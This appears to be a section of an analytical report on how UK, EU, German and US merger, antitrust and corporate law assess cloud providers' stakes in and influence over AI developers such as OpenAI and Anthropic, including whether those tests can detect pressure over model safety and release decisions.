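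The CMA dated Microsoft's material influence to 2019 because of the size of its investment, its supply of computing power and the close practical ties between the companies. Microsoft agreed with this date in May 2024. The admission did Microsoft little harm, because the CMA could no longer act on the 2019 deal and had to prove the higher level of control. OpenAI's initial position, that Microsoft did not even have material influence, was riskier for Microsoft. If the CMA had accepted it, even a modest gain in influence in November 2023 might have been open to review.

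The CMA then examined three possible sources of control.

| Source | Evidence for control | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and governance | Microsoft was the largest investor, met OpenAI's senior managers regularly and used its funding to influence commercial policy | It had few formal rights. OpenAI's nonprofit board grew from four members to ten, and OpenAI raised money from other investors and banks |
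| Computing power | Microsoft was the exclusive supplier for years and could use this to put pressure on OpenAI | From January 2025, OpenAI could buy some new capacity elsewhere |
| Licences | Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology and could influence some of its business plans | OpenAI developed its models independently and sold products that competed with Microsoft's |

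When it assessed governance, the CMA gave more weight to what Microsoft did than to its formal rights. Internal documents from both companies showed that Microsoft had "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy, though the published decision redacts which policy. The CMA did not treat Altman's return to OpenAI as proof of control, partly because Microsoft had hardly any direct contact with OpenAI's directors after his dismissal.

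When the CMA assessed computing power, it gave the most weight to Microsoft's exclusivity as OpenAI's supplier. A right of first refusal replaced that exclusivity in January 2025 and reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, but OpenAI's API still had to run on Azure. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could still use computing power to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI.

The companies' first answers about licences did not fully match their own files. Both made similar submissions about certain consent provisions, but the CMA then found "numerous instances" in their internal documents of something it redacted. It also found that in the second half of 2024 OpenAI had decided against a plan, which is redacted too. The unredacted text shows that the licence affected OpenAI's business, but not whether it ever affected a model's release.

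OpenAI also did things that Microsoft had reason to dislike. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, aimed at Microsoft's own corporate customers. In May 2024 it connected ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as to Microsoft's competing OneDrive. It also found new investors and new suppliers of computing power. The CMA therefore concluded that Microsoft could strongly influence OpenAI's commercial policy but could not determine it.

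*Open and shut?*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, predicts that such examples of independence will matter in future cases. They are more persuasive when the investor objected and lost than when it didn't mind, because an investor may have de facto control without using it every time. Microsoft apparently accepted the Apple deal, so the deal is weak evidence of what would have happened if Microsoft had opposed it.

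### Delay, politics and what the ruling left open

The CMA spent 15 months investigating Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, but only one day on the formal merger inquiry. It launched the inquiry on 4 March 2025 and reached its decision on 5 March, according to the official case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The preparatory stage took up the rest of the time, more than 300 working days. The CMA's average for that stage used to be 65 working days, according to the UK government's *Refining Our Competition Regime* (2026).

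The delay probably made a finding of control less likely. The CMA judged the partnership "in its current form" and put particular weight on the January 2025 changes that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for computing power. It published no finding on whether Microsoft had de facto control earlier, for example in the summer of 2024, when OpenAI still had to buy all its computing power through Microsoft. Macfarlanes suggests that the companies may have changed some terms in response to the investigation. If so, the inquiry reduced Microsoft's influence without an order from the CMA, but it also means companies under investigation can renegotiate terms to fall below the threshold for control.

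Critics can also point to political pressure. The government wanted regulators to encourage growth and investment, and in January 2025, about six weeks before the decision, the chancellor forced out the CMA's chair. JD Supra's *UK Antitrust Regime Set For Further Reform As Government Pushes Growth Agenda* links the removal to wider doubts about the CMA's independence. Macfarlanes thinks the CMA may have been relieved to avoid a contentious review of the partnership.

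None of this shows that ministers influenced the result. The January 2025 contract gave OpenAI more freedom, and the CMA had already declined to take two other AI partnerships further because it found no material influence. An authority that wanted to please ministers could also have written a much milder decision. Macfarlanes itself thinks the facts appear to support the conclusion. But so much of the evidence is redacted that outsiders can't check how close the case was.

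The CMA ruled that it had no power to review the partnership under merger law, so it never decided whether the partnership harmed competition. Its concerns included the risk that Microsoft would restrict other companies' access to OpenAI's models in markets where Microsoft was already strong, such as cloud computing and office software. The CMA could still pursue those concerns under other laws, including the UK's newer rules for powerful digital companies.

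### Why the other cases ended differently

The four other decisions came out between May and November 2024. All the deals went ahead, but for different reasons.

| Deal | Decision | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | No power to review, May 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Merger cleared, September 2024 | No serious harm to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | No power to review, September 2024 | Too small in the UK; influence left undecided |
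| Google and Anthropic | No power to review, November 2024 | No material influence |

Mistral, a French AI developer, was the easiest case. Microsoft had bought €15 million of bonds that would convert into less than 1 per cent of the company, with no board seat or special veto. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA explains that a computing contract can confer material influence if it makes the developer so dependent that the supplier can influence its commercial policy. Signs of this include exclusivity and limits on how the developer sells its technology. Mistral bought most of its computing power elsewhere and could sell its models through other clouds, so it did not depend on Microsoft.

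MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* objected that this dependency test was so vague that it cast suspicion on almost any investment by a large technology company in an AI developer. The criticism has some force because the CMA gave no figure for how much dependence is too much, but a fixed figure would be easy to avoid. If the limit were half a developer's computing power, a supplier could provide 49 per cent and still own the only chips that could run the next model.

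In the Google case, the CMA found no material influence over Anthropic. Google had non-voting shares, convertible notes and a right to advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. Other investors had similar advisory rights, and their interests might conflict with Google's. Anthropic also bought computing power from Amazon and sold Claude through several channels. The CMA found that Google and Anthropic were in frequent contact, mostly on technical matters, but saw no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy.

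The advisory right was in a side letter, a separate agreement that the companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of it only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon's investment. Authorities can easily miss a source of influence if they rely on announced share purchases.

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) left open whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies did not reach the 25 per cent share of supply threshold. Amazon had advisory rights like Google's. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, it also had a right to early notice of any possible change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. This right could discourage other companies from bidding for Anthropic, but it would not help Amazon speed up a model's release.

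Anthropic's UK turnover probably now exceeds the £100 million threshold that has applied since January 2025. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $67 billion a year. If only 1 per cent of that came from the UK, its UK turnover would be about $670 million, several times the threshold. The CMA would still have to find that an investor had recently gained influence. Google bought more Anthropic shares on 20 November 2026, so the four-month limit for that purchase would run until about 20 March 2027. But the shares carry no ordinary votes, and Anthropic has more large suppliers than it did in 2024, so the purchase alone probably gave Google little new influence.

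Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, is the only case of the five that the CMA treated as a merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of its staff, including two of its founders, and paid for a licence to its technology, but bought no controlling stake. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) found that the staff, their know-how and the licence together amounted to a business that had come under Microsoft's control. It added that a team with the right knowledge might amount to a business even without other assets.

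In the Microsoft/Inflection case, the CMA counted ChatGPT as one of Microsoft's products because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Including ChatGPT brought the combined share of UK chatbot visits above 25 per cent. The CMA then cleared the merger because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and competitors did not regard it as much of a threat.

The Inflection decision suggests how the CMA might have reacted if OpenAI's staff had carried out their threat to join Microsoft in November 2023. Since Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, the CMA could probably have treated the move as a merger, and OpenAI was a much stronger competitor than Inflection. But such a review takes months, while the staff could have changed employers within days.

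### Decisive influence in the EU

The EU reviews a deal only if it lets one company exercise "decisive influence" over another on a lasting basis. Willkie calls this a higher threshold than material influence, and many other countries use a similar one.

Under the European Commission's *Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice* (2008), one company can have decisive influence over another if it can either push through or block the other's strategic decisions. A veto over the other company's budget, business plan or appointment of senior managers may be enough. A veto over changes to its constitution or over its dissolution normally isn't, because minority investors commonly have such rights to protect their money. By that test, the approval rights Microsoft received in 2019, which covered restructuring, mergers and dissolution, look more like investor protection than control.

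The EU test is hard to match to the UK's levels of control. The CMA treats a veto over policy as a sign of material influence, and finds de facto control only if the acquirer can determine the target's policy. Under EU law, a veto over certain strategic decisions can amount to control by itself.

Under the Commission's notice, control can also arise from economic dependence. Very important long-term supply agreements, or credit from a supplier or customer, can confer control if the companies also have structural links, such as shareholdings or board seats. A long cloud contract combined with a small stake may therefore confer control, though neither is enough by itself.

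Amazon's relationship with Anthropic has all of these features. Anthropic owes Amazon minimum payments until 2036, and Amazon has lent it money and owns 14.6 per cent of its shares. The Commission would still need to show that these ties let Amazon decide or block Anthropic's strategy, which is difficult because Anthropic also buys from Google, Microsoft and others. The guidance would fit OpenAI's early dependence on Microsoft better, since Microsoft was then OpenAI's only cloud provider and its largest investor.

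Even so, the Commission did not find that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported in May that EU regulators saw no need for a formal investigation because the partnership fell short of a takeover. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, confirmed in June that Microsoft had not acquired control on a lasting basis. She added that the Commission was asking about exclusivity clauses under its separate rules on anti-competitive conduct. The Commission has not published a full decision like the CMA's, so outsiders can't see how it weighed the cloud contract against Microsoft's stake.

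The European Commission regarded Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team as a merger. It dropped the case in September 2024, after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not ask the Commission to review deals they had no power to review themselves.

### Germany's lower threshold

Germany can review links that fall well short of decisive influence. A purchase that brings an investor to 25 per cent of a company's capital or votes counts as a merger. So does any other link that gives the investor a "competitively significant influence". The 25 per cent rule applies to capital as well as votes, so it covers non-voting shares. Amazon would own 23.6 per cent of Anthropic if it converted all its notes, just below the threshold.

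The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, decided on 15 November 2023 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It considered that Microsoft had gained competitively significant influence through its 2019 investment and the close cooperation that came with it. But the authority can review a deal only if the company concerned has substantial operations in Germany, and OpenAI had none in 2019. It said it would look again if Microsoft increased its influence.

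The British and German authorities both dated Microsoft's influence over OpenAI to 2019, but neither reviewed the deal at the time. Because they used different legal tests, their agreement is good evidence that the influence began well before ChatGPT. It also suggests that a lower threshold for influence would not have helped them much in reviewing the deal, since OpenAI's small presence in each country was a bigger obstacle in 2019.

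### Proposed changes

In January 2026 the UK government proposed to narrow the CMA's tests, which it called "too open" in its consultation. Legislation would specify which factors the CMA may consider when it assesses material influence, replacing the current open-ended list. Bird & Bird expects the change to narrow the CMA's powers (*UK Government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime*).

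Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* argues that the proposed lists are still broad and that the CMA would keep significant discretion. Cleary Gottlieb's *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* says the proposals "do not go far enough", because the CMA has sometimes stretched its tests to cover deals with little connection to the UK. The CMA's *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* response supports "the vast majority" of the package.

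For AI partnerships, the wording on supply contracts would matter most. The CMA's finding against Microsoft relied heavily on computing power and licences, because Microsoft had few formal rights at OpenAI. If a closed list of factors covered only votes, board seats and vetoes, a cloud provider could gain the same influence without any review. The CMA could probably reach the same conclusion if the list also included commercial dependence.

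On 13 May 2026 the government announced a Competition Reform Bill that would also give the CMA's board a role in merger decisions, replacing the independent panel that now decides in-depth cases (Menon, 2026, *Overhaul of UK CMA's panel system outlined in Competition Reform Bill*). Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* notes that the announcement came before any formal response to the consultation. That government has since left office, and at the end of October the UK government's *Refining our competition regime* web page still listed the consultation replies as under analysis. The open-ended test remains in force until Parliament changes it.

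The EU is instead revising how it judges a deal's effects on competition once it has the power to review the deal. The Commission published draft merger guidelines in the first half of 2026 that give more weight to a deal's benefits, such as innovation and investment. In Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, lawyers at Slaughter and May called them a recalibration, not a revolution. The guidelines would not make it easier or harder to show that a cloud provider controls a developer.

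### Could these tests catch pressure over one model?

Delaying a model for safety reasons is also a commercial decision because it affects what the developer can sell and when, so it falls within "policy" as the CMA defines it. If a contract let Microsoft approve OpenAI's release dates, the CMA would have to count that right as evidence of influence.

Merger authorities would find it much harder to catch pressure over a single release. Suppose a cloud provider and a developer disagree about twenty decisions in two years. The developer gets its way on nineteen, including its choice of investors and a partnership with the provider's competitor. On the twentieth, the provider gets the developer to release a model before its safety tests are finished. An authority that weighed all twenty decisions would probably find material influence at most, even though the release could matter more for safety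 than the other nineteen combined.

If the provider already had material influence, the authority could not use merger law to act on that release, because the provider would not have moved up a level of control. Even a move to de facto control would only start the review. The authority would then have to show harm to competition, and an early release might increase competition by giving customers another model to choose from. When the CMA looked at Microsoft and OpenAI, it was concerned about competitors' access to models, not about whether OpenAI tested them properly.

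OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. But the CMA does not examine any decision to delay or restrict a model on safety grounds in its published reasoning, so its finding that Microsoft lacked de facto control is only indirect evidence about who controls safety decisions.

The authorities' powers to demand documents may be more useful here than their legal tests. The CMA read messages between senior executives and found evidence that the companies' first answers had left out. If a cloud provider had pressed in writing for an early release, the authorities might find the message. The public might still not learn of it, because the companies can ask the CMA to redact confidential business information.

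A provider with its own copy of a model can release it without needing to influence the developer, as Microsoft reportedly did in the Bing test in India. Merger authorities can count a licence as a source of influence over the developer's policy, but Microsoft's decisions about its own copy are part of Microsoft's policy, not the developer's.

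## What can US antitrust law detect in these deals?

The FTC and the Justice Department, which share enforcement of US antitrust law, can challenge the purchase of even a small, non-voting stake if it may weaken competition. Unlike their UK and EU counterparts, they don't have to find that the investor has gained influence or control. But they may not learn of the purchase in time, because a company generally has to report a share purchase in advance only if the shares can carry votes for directors, and Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic.

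| Law | What the authorities look for | Must they show control? |
|---|---|---|
| Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act | A large purchase of voting shares or assets, before it closes | Only for stakes in partnerships and similar businesses |
| Clayton Act, Section 7 | A purchase that may substantially lessen competition | No |
| Clayton Act, Section 8 | One person serving as a director or officer of two competitors | No |
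| FTC Act, Section 5 | An unfair method of competition | No |
| FTC Act, Section 6(b) | Facts for a study, which companies must supply | No |

### Which purchases companies must report

The HSR Act requires companies to report large purchases to both agencies and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) puts the 2026 minimum for reporting at $133.9 million, counting everything the buyer will hold after the purchase. A company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $53,088 a day.

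Deals worth up to $535.5 million generally must be reported only if one side has at least $267.8 million in assets or annual sales and the other has at least $26.8 million (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Above $535.5 million, the companies' size doesn't matter. An investor that keeps buying must report again when the value of its holding passes certain higher thresholds, including $1.339 billion, according to a table on the legal site Mondaq.

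The cloud companies' investments are far above these figures, but for shares the Act covers only "voting securities", which let the holder vote for directors either now or after conversion. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares in Anthropic still carry a vote on changes to their own class, but that doesn't make them voting securities. The table shows a cloud provider investing in a developer in stages.

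| What the provider does | Must it report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buys $2 billion of non-voting shares | No | They carry no vote for directors |
| Buys a $3 billion note that can convert into voting shares | No | The rules exempt convertible securities that carry no vote yet |
| Converts the note into voting shares worth $6 billion | Yes, before converting, unless exempt | Conversion counts as a new purchase |
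| Converts the note into non-voting shares instead | No | It still has no vote for directors |

According to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon converted some of its notes into preferred stock in early 2026. Amazon's filing described its preferred stock as non-voting, so the conversion probably didn't have to be reported. If its remaining notes convert into Class N, that probably wouldn't have to be reported either. A buyer of $600 million of Anthropic's voting shares, by contrast, would have to report the purchase or qualify for an exemption.

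The best-known exemption is for passive investors. It covers holdings of up to 10 per cent of a company's voting securities if the investor does not intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions. The FTC has long treated conduct such as nominating a director or competing with the company as inconsistent with a passive purpose. If Google bought 3 per cent of Anthropic's voting shares, it would struggle to use the exemption because Gemini competes with Claude. A pension fund with the same stake could probably use it.

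Different rules applied to Microsoft's early investments in OpenAI because OpenAI's capped-profit company was not a corporation. An investor in a non-corporate business has to report only if it gains a right to at least half of the profits, or of the assets if the business closes. OpenAI has had ordinary shares since October 2025, but if only the OpenAI Foundation can elect its directors, Microsoft's 27 per cent stake may not consist of voting securities either. The arrangements that limit investors' voting power at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore also tend to mean that the investments don't have to be reported.

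### The dispute over the form

Companies that have to report a deal are using the old form again. The much longer form that the FTC introduced in February 2025 asked about supply relationships between the buyer and the target, and about directors who also held posts at competing companies. Those questions would have been relevant to a cloud provider buying voting shares in its own customer.

A federal court in Texas struck down the new premerger notification form on 12 February 2026. The National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026) reports that the form had roughly tripled the time and cost of filing, by the FTC's estimate, and that the court found the agency hadn't shown the extra information to be "necessary and appropriate". On 19 March an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling. The law firm Katten notes that companies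 may still use the longer form voluntarily.

Later that month, the agencies asked for public comments on a better form, according to another law firm, Paul, Weiss. The appeal has been on hold since 26 May, and Squire Patton Boggs reports that the FTC hopes to publish any new proposal by the end of 2026. The dispute has had little effect on cloud investments so far, because a company that buys non-voting shares doesn't have to fill in either form.

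### Small stakes under Section 7

An unreported purchase can still be illegal. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits buying "the whole or any part" of another company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. The section sets no minimum percentage and does not mention control. It exempts shares bought solely for investment, but not if the owner uses them, "by voting or otherwise", to reduce competition.

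In 1957 the Supreme Court applied Section 7 to a supplier with a minority stake in its customer. The chemical company du Pont had bought about 23 per cent of General Motors four decades earlier and supplied much of the carmaker's paint and fabric. The court ruled that the stake was likely to give du Pont an unfair advantage over other suppliers. It assessed the likely effect as of 1949, when the government sued, rather than as of the share purchase. Microsoft's 2019 investment is too old for UK merger review, but its age alone would therefore not prevent a US case.

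Like du Pont, Amazon has a stake in a large customer, Anthropic. But Amazon's shares, unlike du Pont's, carry no votes, and Anthropic buys computing power from several competing companies. The lack of votes wouldn't rule out an antitrust case. In 2005 a federal appeals court allowed a case to proceed against Dairy Farmers of America, a cooperative that owned half of each of two competing dairies but had given up its votes in one. The court reasoned that a stake could reduce competition even if its owner had no control.

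The two agencies' 2023 guidelines identify three ways this can happen. The investor may influence the company, learn its confidential plans, or compete less hard against it. Suppose Gemini wins a customer from Claude that is worth $100 in profit to either company. Google owns 13.4 per cent of Anthropic, so it gains $100 and loses $13.40 on its shares. If Google also loses $20 that it earned by hosting Claude for that customer, its net gain falls to $66.60. Google still has good reason to compete, but less than it would without its ties to Anthropic.

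To win, the government would need to show that such effects were likely to substantially reduce competition in a particular market. That would be difficult while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep releasing competing models. The FTC also now challenges mergers only in federal court, not before its own judges, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*.

### The observer seat Microsoft gave up

Section 8 of the Clayton Act prohibits one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. In 2026 the ban applies if each corporation has capital, surplus and undivided profits totalling more than $54.4 million. It doesn't apply if their competing sales are small, for instance less than 2 per cent of either corporation's total sales.

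Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, writing that the new board had made good progress and an observer was no longer necessary. Apple, which had reportedly been about to get an observer seat too, didn't take one. Competition authorities were examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI at the time, so antitrust pressure may have contributed to its decision, but no authority had ordered it to leave.

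An observer is neither a director nor an officer, so Section 8, read literally, never applied. But in a joint filing in Musk's lawsuit in January 2025, the FTC and the Justice Department argued that companies should not be able to avoid the ban by appointing an observer, and that a resignation does not automatically end a claim. Few courts have considered the point. Reid Hoffman, who sat on the full boards of both companies until March 2023, fits the wording of the law much more closely.

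Even Hoffman's position may have been lawful because of the exception for small competing sales. Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2023 was about $212 billion, so the 2 per cent limit was about $4.2 billion. Its sales of AI products that competed with OpenAI's were probably well below that. But if chatbots also compete with search engines, Microsoft's roughly $12 billion of search and news advertising would take it over the limit. Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in both AI and search advertising in its annual report, about three weeks after giving up its observer seat.

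OpenAI replaced observer seats with regular meetings for its main partners and investors. Section 8 doesn't cover such meetings, so Microsoft could lose its observer seat and still learn much of what it had heard at board meetings. Other antitrust laws limit what competitors may tell each other, but to enforce them the authorities would need evidence of what people said.

### The FTC's Microsoft investigation

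Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the agency act against "unfair methods of competition", including some conduct that other antitrust laws don't cover. For example, if a cloud provider withheld promised chips until a developer agreed not to use another cloud, the FTC could challenge that pressure without having to identify an unlawful share purchase.

The FTC is investigating Microsoft under US antitrust law. Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024) reports that the agency opened a broad inquiry in November 2024, after more than a year of informal interviews with competitors and business partners. Fortune (2025) reported that Andrew Ferguson continued the inquiry after becoming the agency's chair. Most of the questions to Microsoft were about software licensing, including about complaints that the company makes its products more expensive or difficult to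 use on other clouds.

About a third of the FTC's questions concerned AI. The agency asked for the cost of training models and other records from as far back as 2016. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reports that these questions reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI. Holmes reports in *Microsoft’s AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe* that officials also asked competitors about Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's models and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

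In early 2026 the FTC sent compulsory demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. The investigation was still open around midyear, with no formal complaint (Feiner, 2026, *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*). William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, told Feiner that agencies tend to gather this kind of information in the earlier stages of an investigation. The FTC then had only two commissioners, both Republicans, who could close the case quietly. It does not appear to have filed a complaint by early December.

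Microsoft and OpenAI have since changed some of the terms the FTC asked about. Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models ended in April 2026, so an order against that exclusivity would now achieve little. The concern that Microsoft cancelled projects because of its investment does not depend on that right, but the FTC would have to show what Microsoft would have built if it had not invested in OpenAI.

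### AI investments in the Google search case

In *United States v. Google*, the government asked a court to make Google, a cloud provider, sell its stakes in AI developers. Judge Amit Mehta had ruled in August 2024 that Google illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and search text advertising, mainly through exclusive contracts with phone makers and browser companies. One of the remedies the government proposed that November would have barred Google from owning any interest in a competing search company or "query-based AI product", a category that included Claude.

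Anthropic objected in a February 2025 filing, arguing that a forced sale would lower its market value and make it harder to develop new products, which would strengthen its much larger competitors. The law firm Mintz (2025) quotes Anthropic's warning that the remedy would create "the very injury to competition" that the government wanted to prevent.

On 7 March 2025, the government dropped its proposal to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. The US Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) explains that evidence gathered since November showed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", but that the government was still concerned that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025) reported that Google could keep its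 existing stakes but would have to notify the authorities before investing in more AI companies.

The proposed notice rule went well beyond the HSR Act. Google would have had to give 30 days' notice before buying "any interest" in a company with a generative AI product, or before starting or expanding a partnership with one, unless the deal was already reportable under the HSR Act. The rule would therefore have covered non-voting shares and probably large cloud agreements. If it had been in force in April 2026, the Justice Department would probably have had a month to examine Google's new commitment to Anthropic before the deal closed.

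Judge Mehta rejected the reporting rule in September 2025. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), he explained that a remedy must fit the illegal conduct, and that Google's violations had not involved an acquisition or joint venture. A court had refused a similar but broader reporting rule for Microsoft in 2002 for much the same reasons. Mehta did not decide whether Google's stake in Anthropic harmed competition, so the ruling doesn't prevent a separate Section 7 case.

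The final remedy does apply to some of Google's own AI products. For six years, Google may not make exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app, such as one that requires a phone maker to exclude other chatbots. Both sides have appealed. In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), the US Department of Justice challenges only Mehta's refusal to ban Google's payments for distribution, so the notice rule is unlikely to return in this case.

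### Would tighter scrutiny help competition?

Supporters of tighter scrutiny worry about foreclosure, in which a supplier denies competitors something they need. Suppose a cloud provider owns 15 per cent of developer A, and a competitor, B, asks to rent chips. Renting to B would earn the provider $10 million more than the next-best use of the chips, but would cost A $50 million in lost profit. The provider's share of that loss is $7.5 million, so it rents to B. With a 25 per cent stake, its share would be $12.5 million, and it would do better to refuse.

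A provider's own models can give it a stronger reason to refuse chips to a developer than a stake in that developer's rival does. If renting the chips to developer B would cost the provider $15 million in sales of its own model, it would refuse even without a stake in developer A. Making Google sell its Anthropic shares would therefore leave Google with much of its incentive to deny chips to other developers.

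The information that providers receive is a more direct concern. For example, weekly revenue figures like those in the FTC's staff study could help a provider price a competing model. Limiting who sees such data would reduce this risk without reducing the developer's funding.

The main argument against tighter scrutiny is that cloud companies' money helped create the competition the authorities want to protect. Without that money, Anthropic might have remained a small research company and left the market to OpenAI and Google. This argument was stronger in 2023 than in 2026, when Anthropic could raise most of what it needed from other investors.

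Forcing a company to sell its existing shares in Anthropic would not take cash from Anthropic either, but it could lower the share price and deprive Anthropic of later investments from that company.

The funding argument is less convincing as a defence of restrictive contract terms. Google could have invested without a right to delay Anthropic's launches on other clouds or see its customer data. Authorities could allow the investment but prohibit such terms. This would do more for competition than forcing Google to sell its stake, unless the stake itself proved to be the main problem.

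It's unclear how far the Trump administration wants to take antitrust scrutiny of these partnerships. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) suggests that the administration's emphasis on AI innovation and American dominance is changing the FTC's priorities, but the agency has continued its Microsoft investigation. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, a Supreme Court decision has since left the FTC as dependent on the White House as the Justice Department is. An administration in conflict with a developer, as Trump's has been with Anthropic, could therefore pressure that developer by scrutinizing its investors. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

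### Why competitive harm and safety authority can come apart

An antitrust case could succeed without showing that a cloud provider had any power over safety decisions. A provider could also gain that power without breaking antitrust law.

| Hypothetical case | Harm to competition? | Has safety authority moved? |
|---|---|---|
| Google competes less hard with Claude because it owns Anthropic shares | Possibly | No |
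| A provider denies chips to its partner's competitors | Possibly | No |
| A small developer lets its cloud provider decide when its models are safe to release | Probably not, if customers have many alternatives | Yes |
| Two leading developers agree to pause training | Possibly | No, each still makes its own safety decisions |

In the third case, an antitrust court would have no obvious harm to competition to remedy, even if the provider released a dangerous model early. If the FTC proved that Microsoft cancelled its own AI projects because of its OpenAI investment, it still would not have shown that the investment changed who approves OpenAI's releases.

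In the fourth case, antitrust law could hinder a safety decision. A developer can legally pause alone, but an agreement between competitors to limit development could be an illegal restraint of trade. In September 2026, AI companies were seeking antitrust exemptions to make such agreements. Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both this protection and more safety regulation, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Without an exemption, a developer that fears losing its lead by pausing can't safely rely on a private agreement that its competitors will pause too.

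## What can corporate law and company accounts show about control?

A developer's corporate documents can show who elects its directors and which decisions need an investor's consent, but they rarely show whether the board dropped a plan because it expected an investor to object. The investor's accounts add some evidence, because accounting rules require a company to judge how much influence it has over a business it partly owns.

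### How to read a developer's documents

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. A reader therefore first checks the charter, which every corporation must file with the state, for exceptions, and then turns to the contracts. The company may promise certain owners vetoes, board seats or information in a stockholder or investor agreement, and its loans, leases and supply contracts may contain penalties.

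| Right | Where it usually appears | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Charter | Who elects and removes each director, and how many votes each director has |
| Veto or consent | Charter, stockholder or investor agreement | Whether the list of actions includes launches, budgets or borrowing |
| Default trigger | Loan, note and lease agreements | Which events raise the cost or let the lender demand its money |
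| Amendment | Charter, trust agreement and each contract | Who can change the other rights, and with what majority |

Counting board seats can be misleading, because a Delaware charter may give one director more votes than another. If six directors have one vote each and a seventh has five, the seventh needs only one ally for a majority.

A clause can also discourage an action without forbidding it. The Anthropic charter of September 2026 let the board issue new stock by a simple majority, according to loops. But if the preferred shareholders' director hadn't approved certain stock issues, anti-dilution provisions took effect. Such provisions usually compensate existing investors with better conversion terms, so the board could go ahead, but other shareholders would bear the cost.

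Default triggers work in a similar way. Rijo describes a higher "Breach Period" interest rate on the notes that Anthropic issues to Broadcom in place of rent. On $10 billion of these notes, the higher rate would add $400 million of interest in the first year. Its effect on control depends on what starts a Breach Period. If a missed payment does but a delayed model doesn't, the clause puts no direct pressure on release decisions.

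### What outsiders don't see

Some charters refer to a document that nobody outside the company can read, as an earlier Anthropic charter did. Side letters are even harder to find, because the main contract may not mention them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority learned of Google's advisory rights at Anthropic about 18 months after the companies signed the agreement granting them.

Redaction can hide the size of a penalty even if it leaves the penalty visible. The revenue targets in Google's funding agreement are blacked out, so a reader can see that a delay might cost Anthropic an instalment, but can't tell how close Anthropic is to missing the target. US securities rules also let a company leave out contracts made in the ordinary course of business, unless it depends on them substantially. The company is the first to decide whether it does, and outsiders usually can't check that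 decision.

Investors with non-voting shares can escape another set of disclosures. A prospectus has sections on principal shareholders and on deals with related persons, and Anthropic's prospectus defines both groups by voting securities. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, notes that Amazon and Google therefore fall outside the sections meant to reveal such relationships. It also compared the prospectus with the 2026 filings of Anthropic's partners and found eighteen relationships, of which both sides had named only four. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai, for example, although Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to it.

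### Delaware's older test for a controlling stockholder

An ordinary stockholder may vote in its own interest, but a controlling stockholder owes fiduciary duties and must not use its power to enrich itself at the expense of the company and its other owners. If it makes a deal with the company, it may have to prove in court that the deal was fair.

Before 2025, Delaware courts recognised control where a shareholder held a majority of the votes, or where a shareholder without a majority actually controlled either the business in general or the particular transaction in dispute. Judges differed about control without a majority, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2026). Judges in a functional school considered every source of influence and could find control at fairly low levels of voting power. Those in a formal school looked for influence equal to a majority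 owner's and treated one-third of the votes as a practical minimum.

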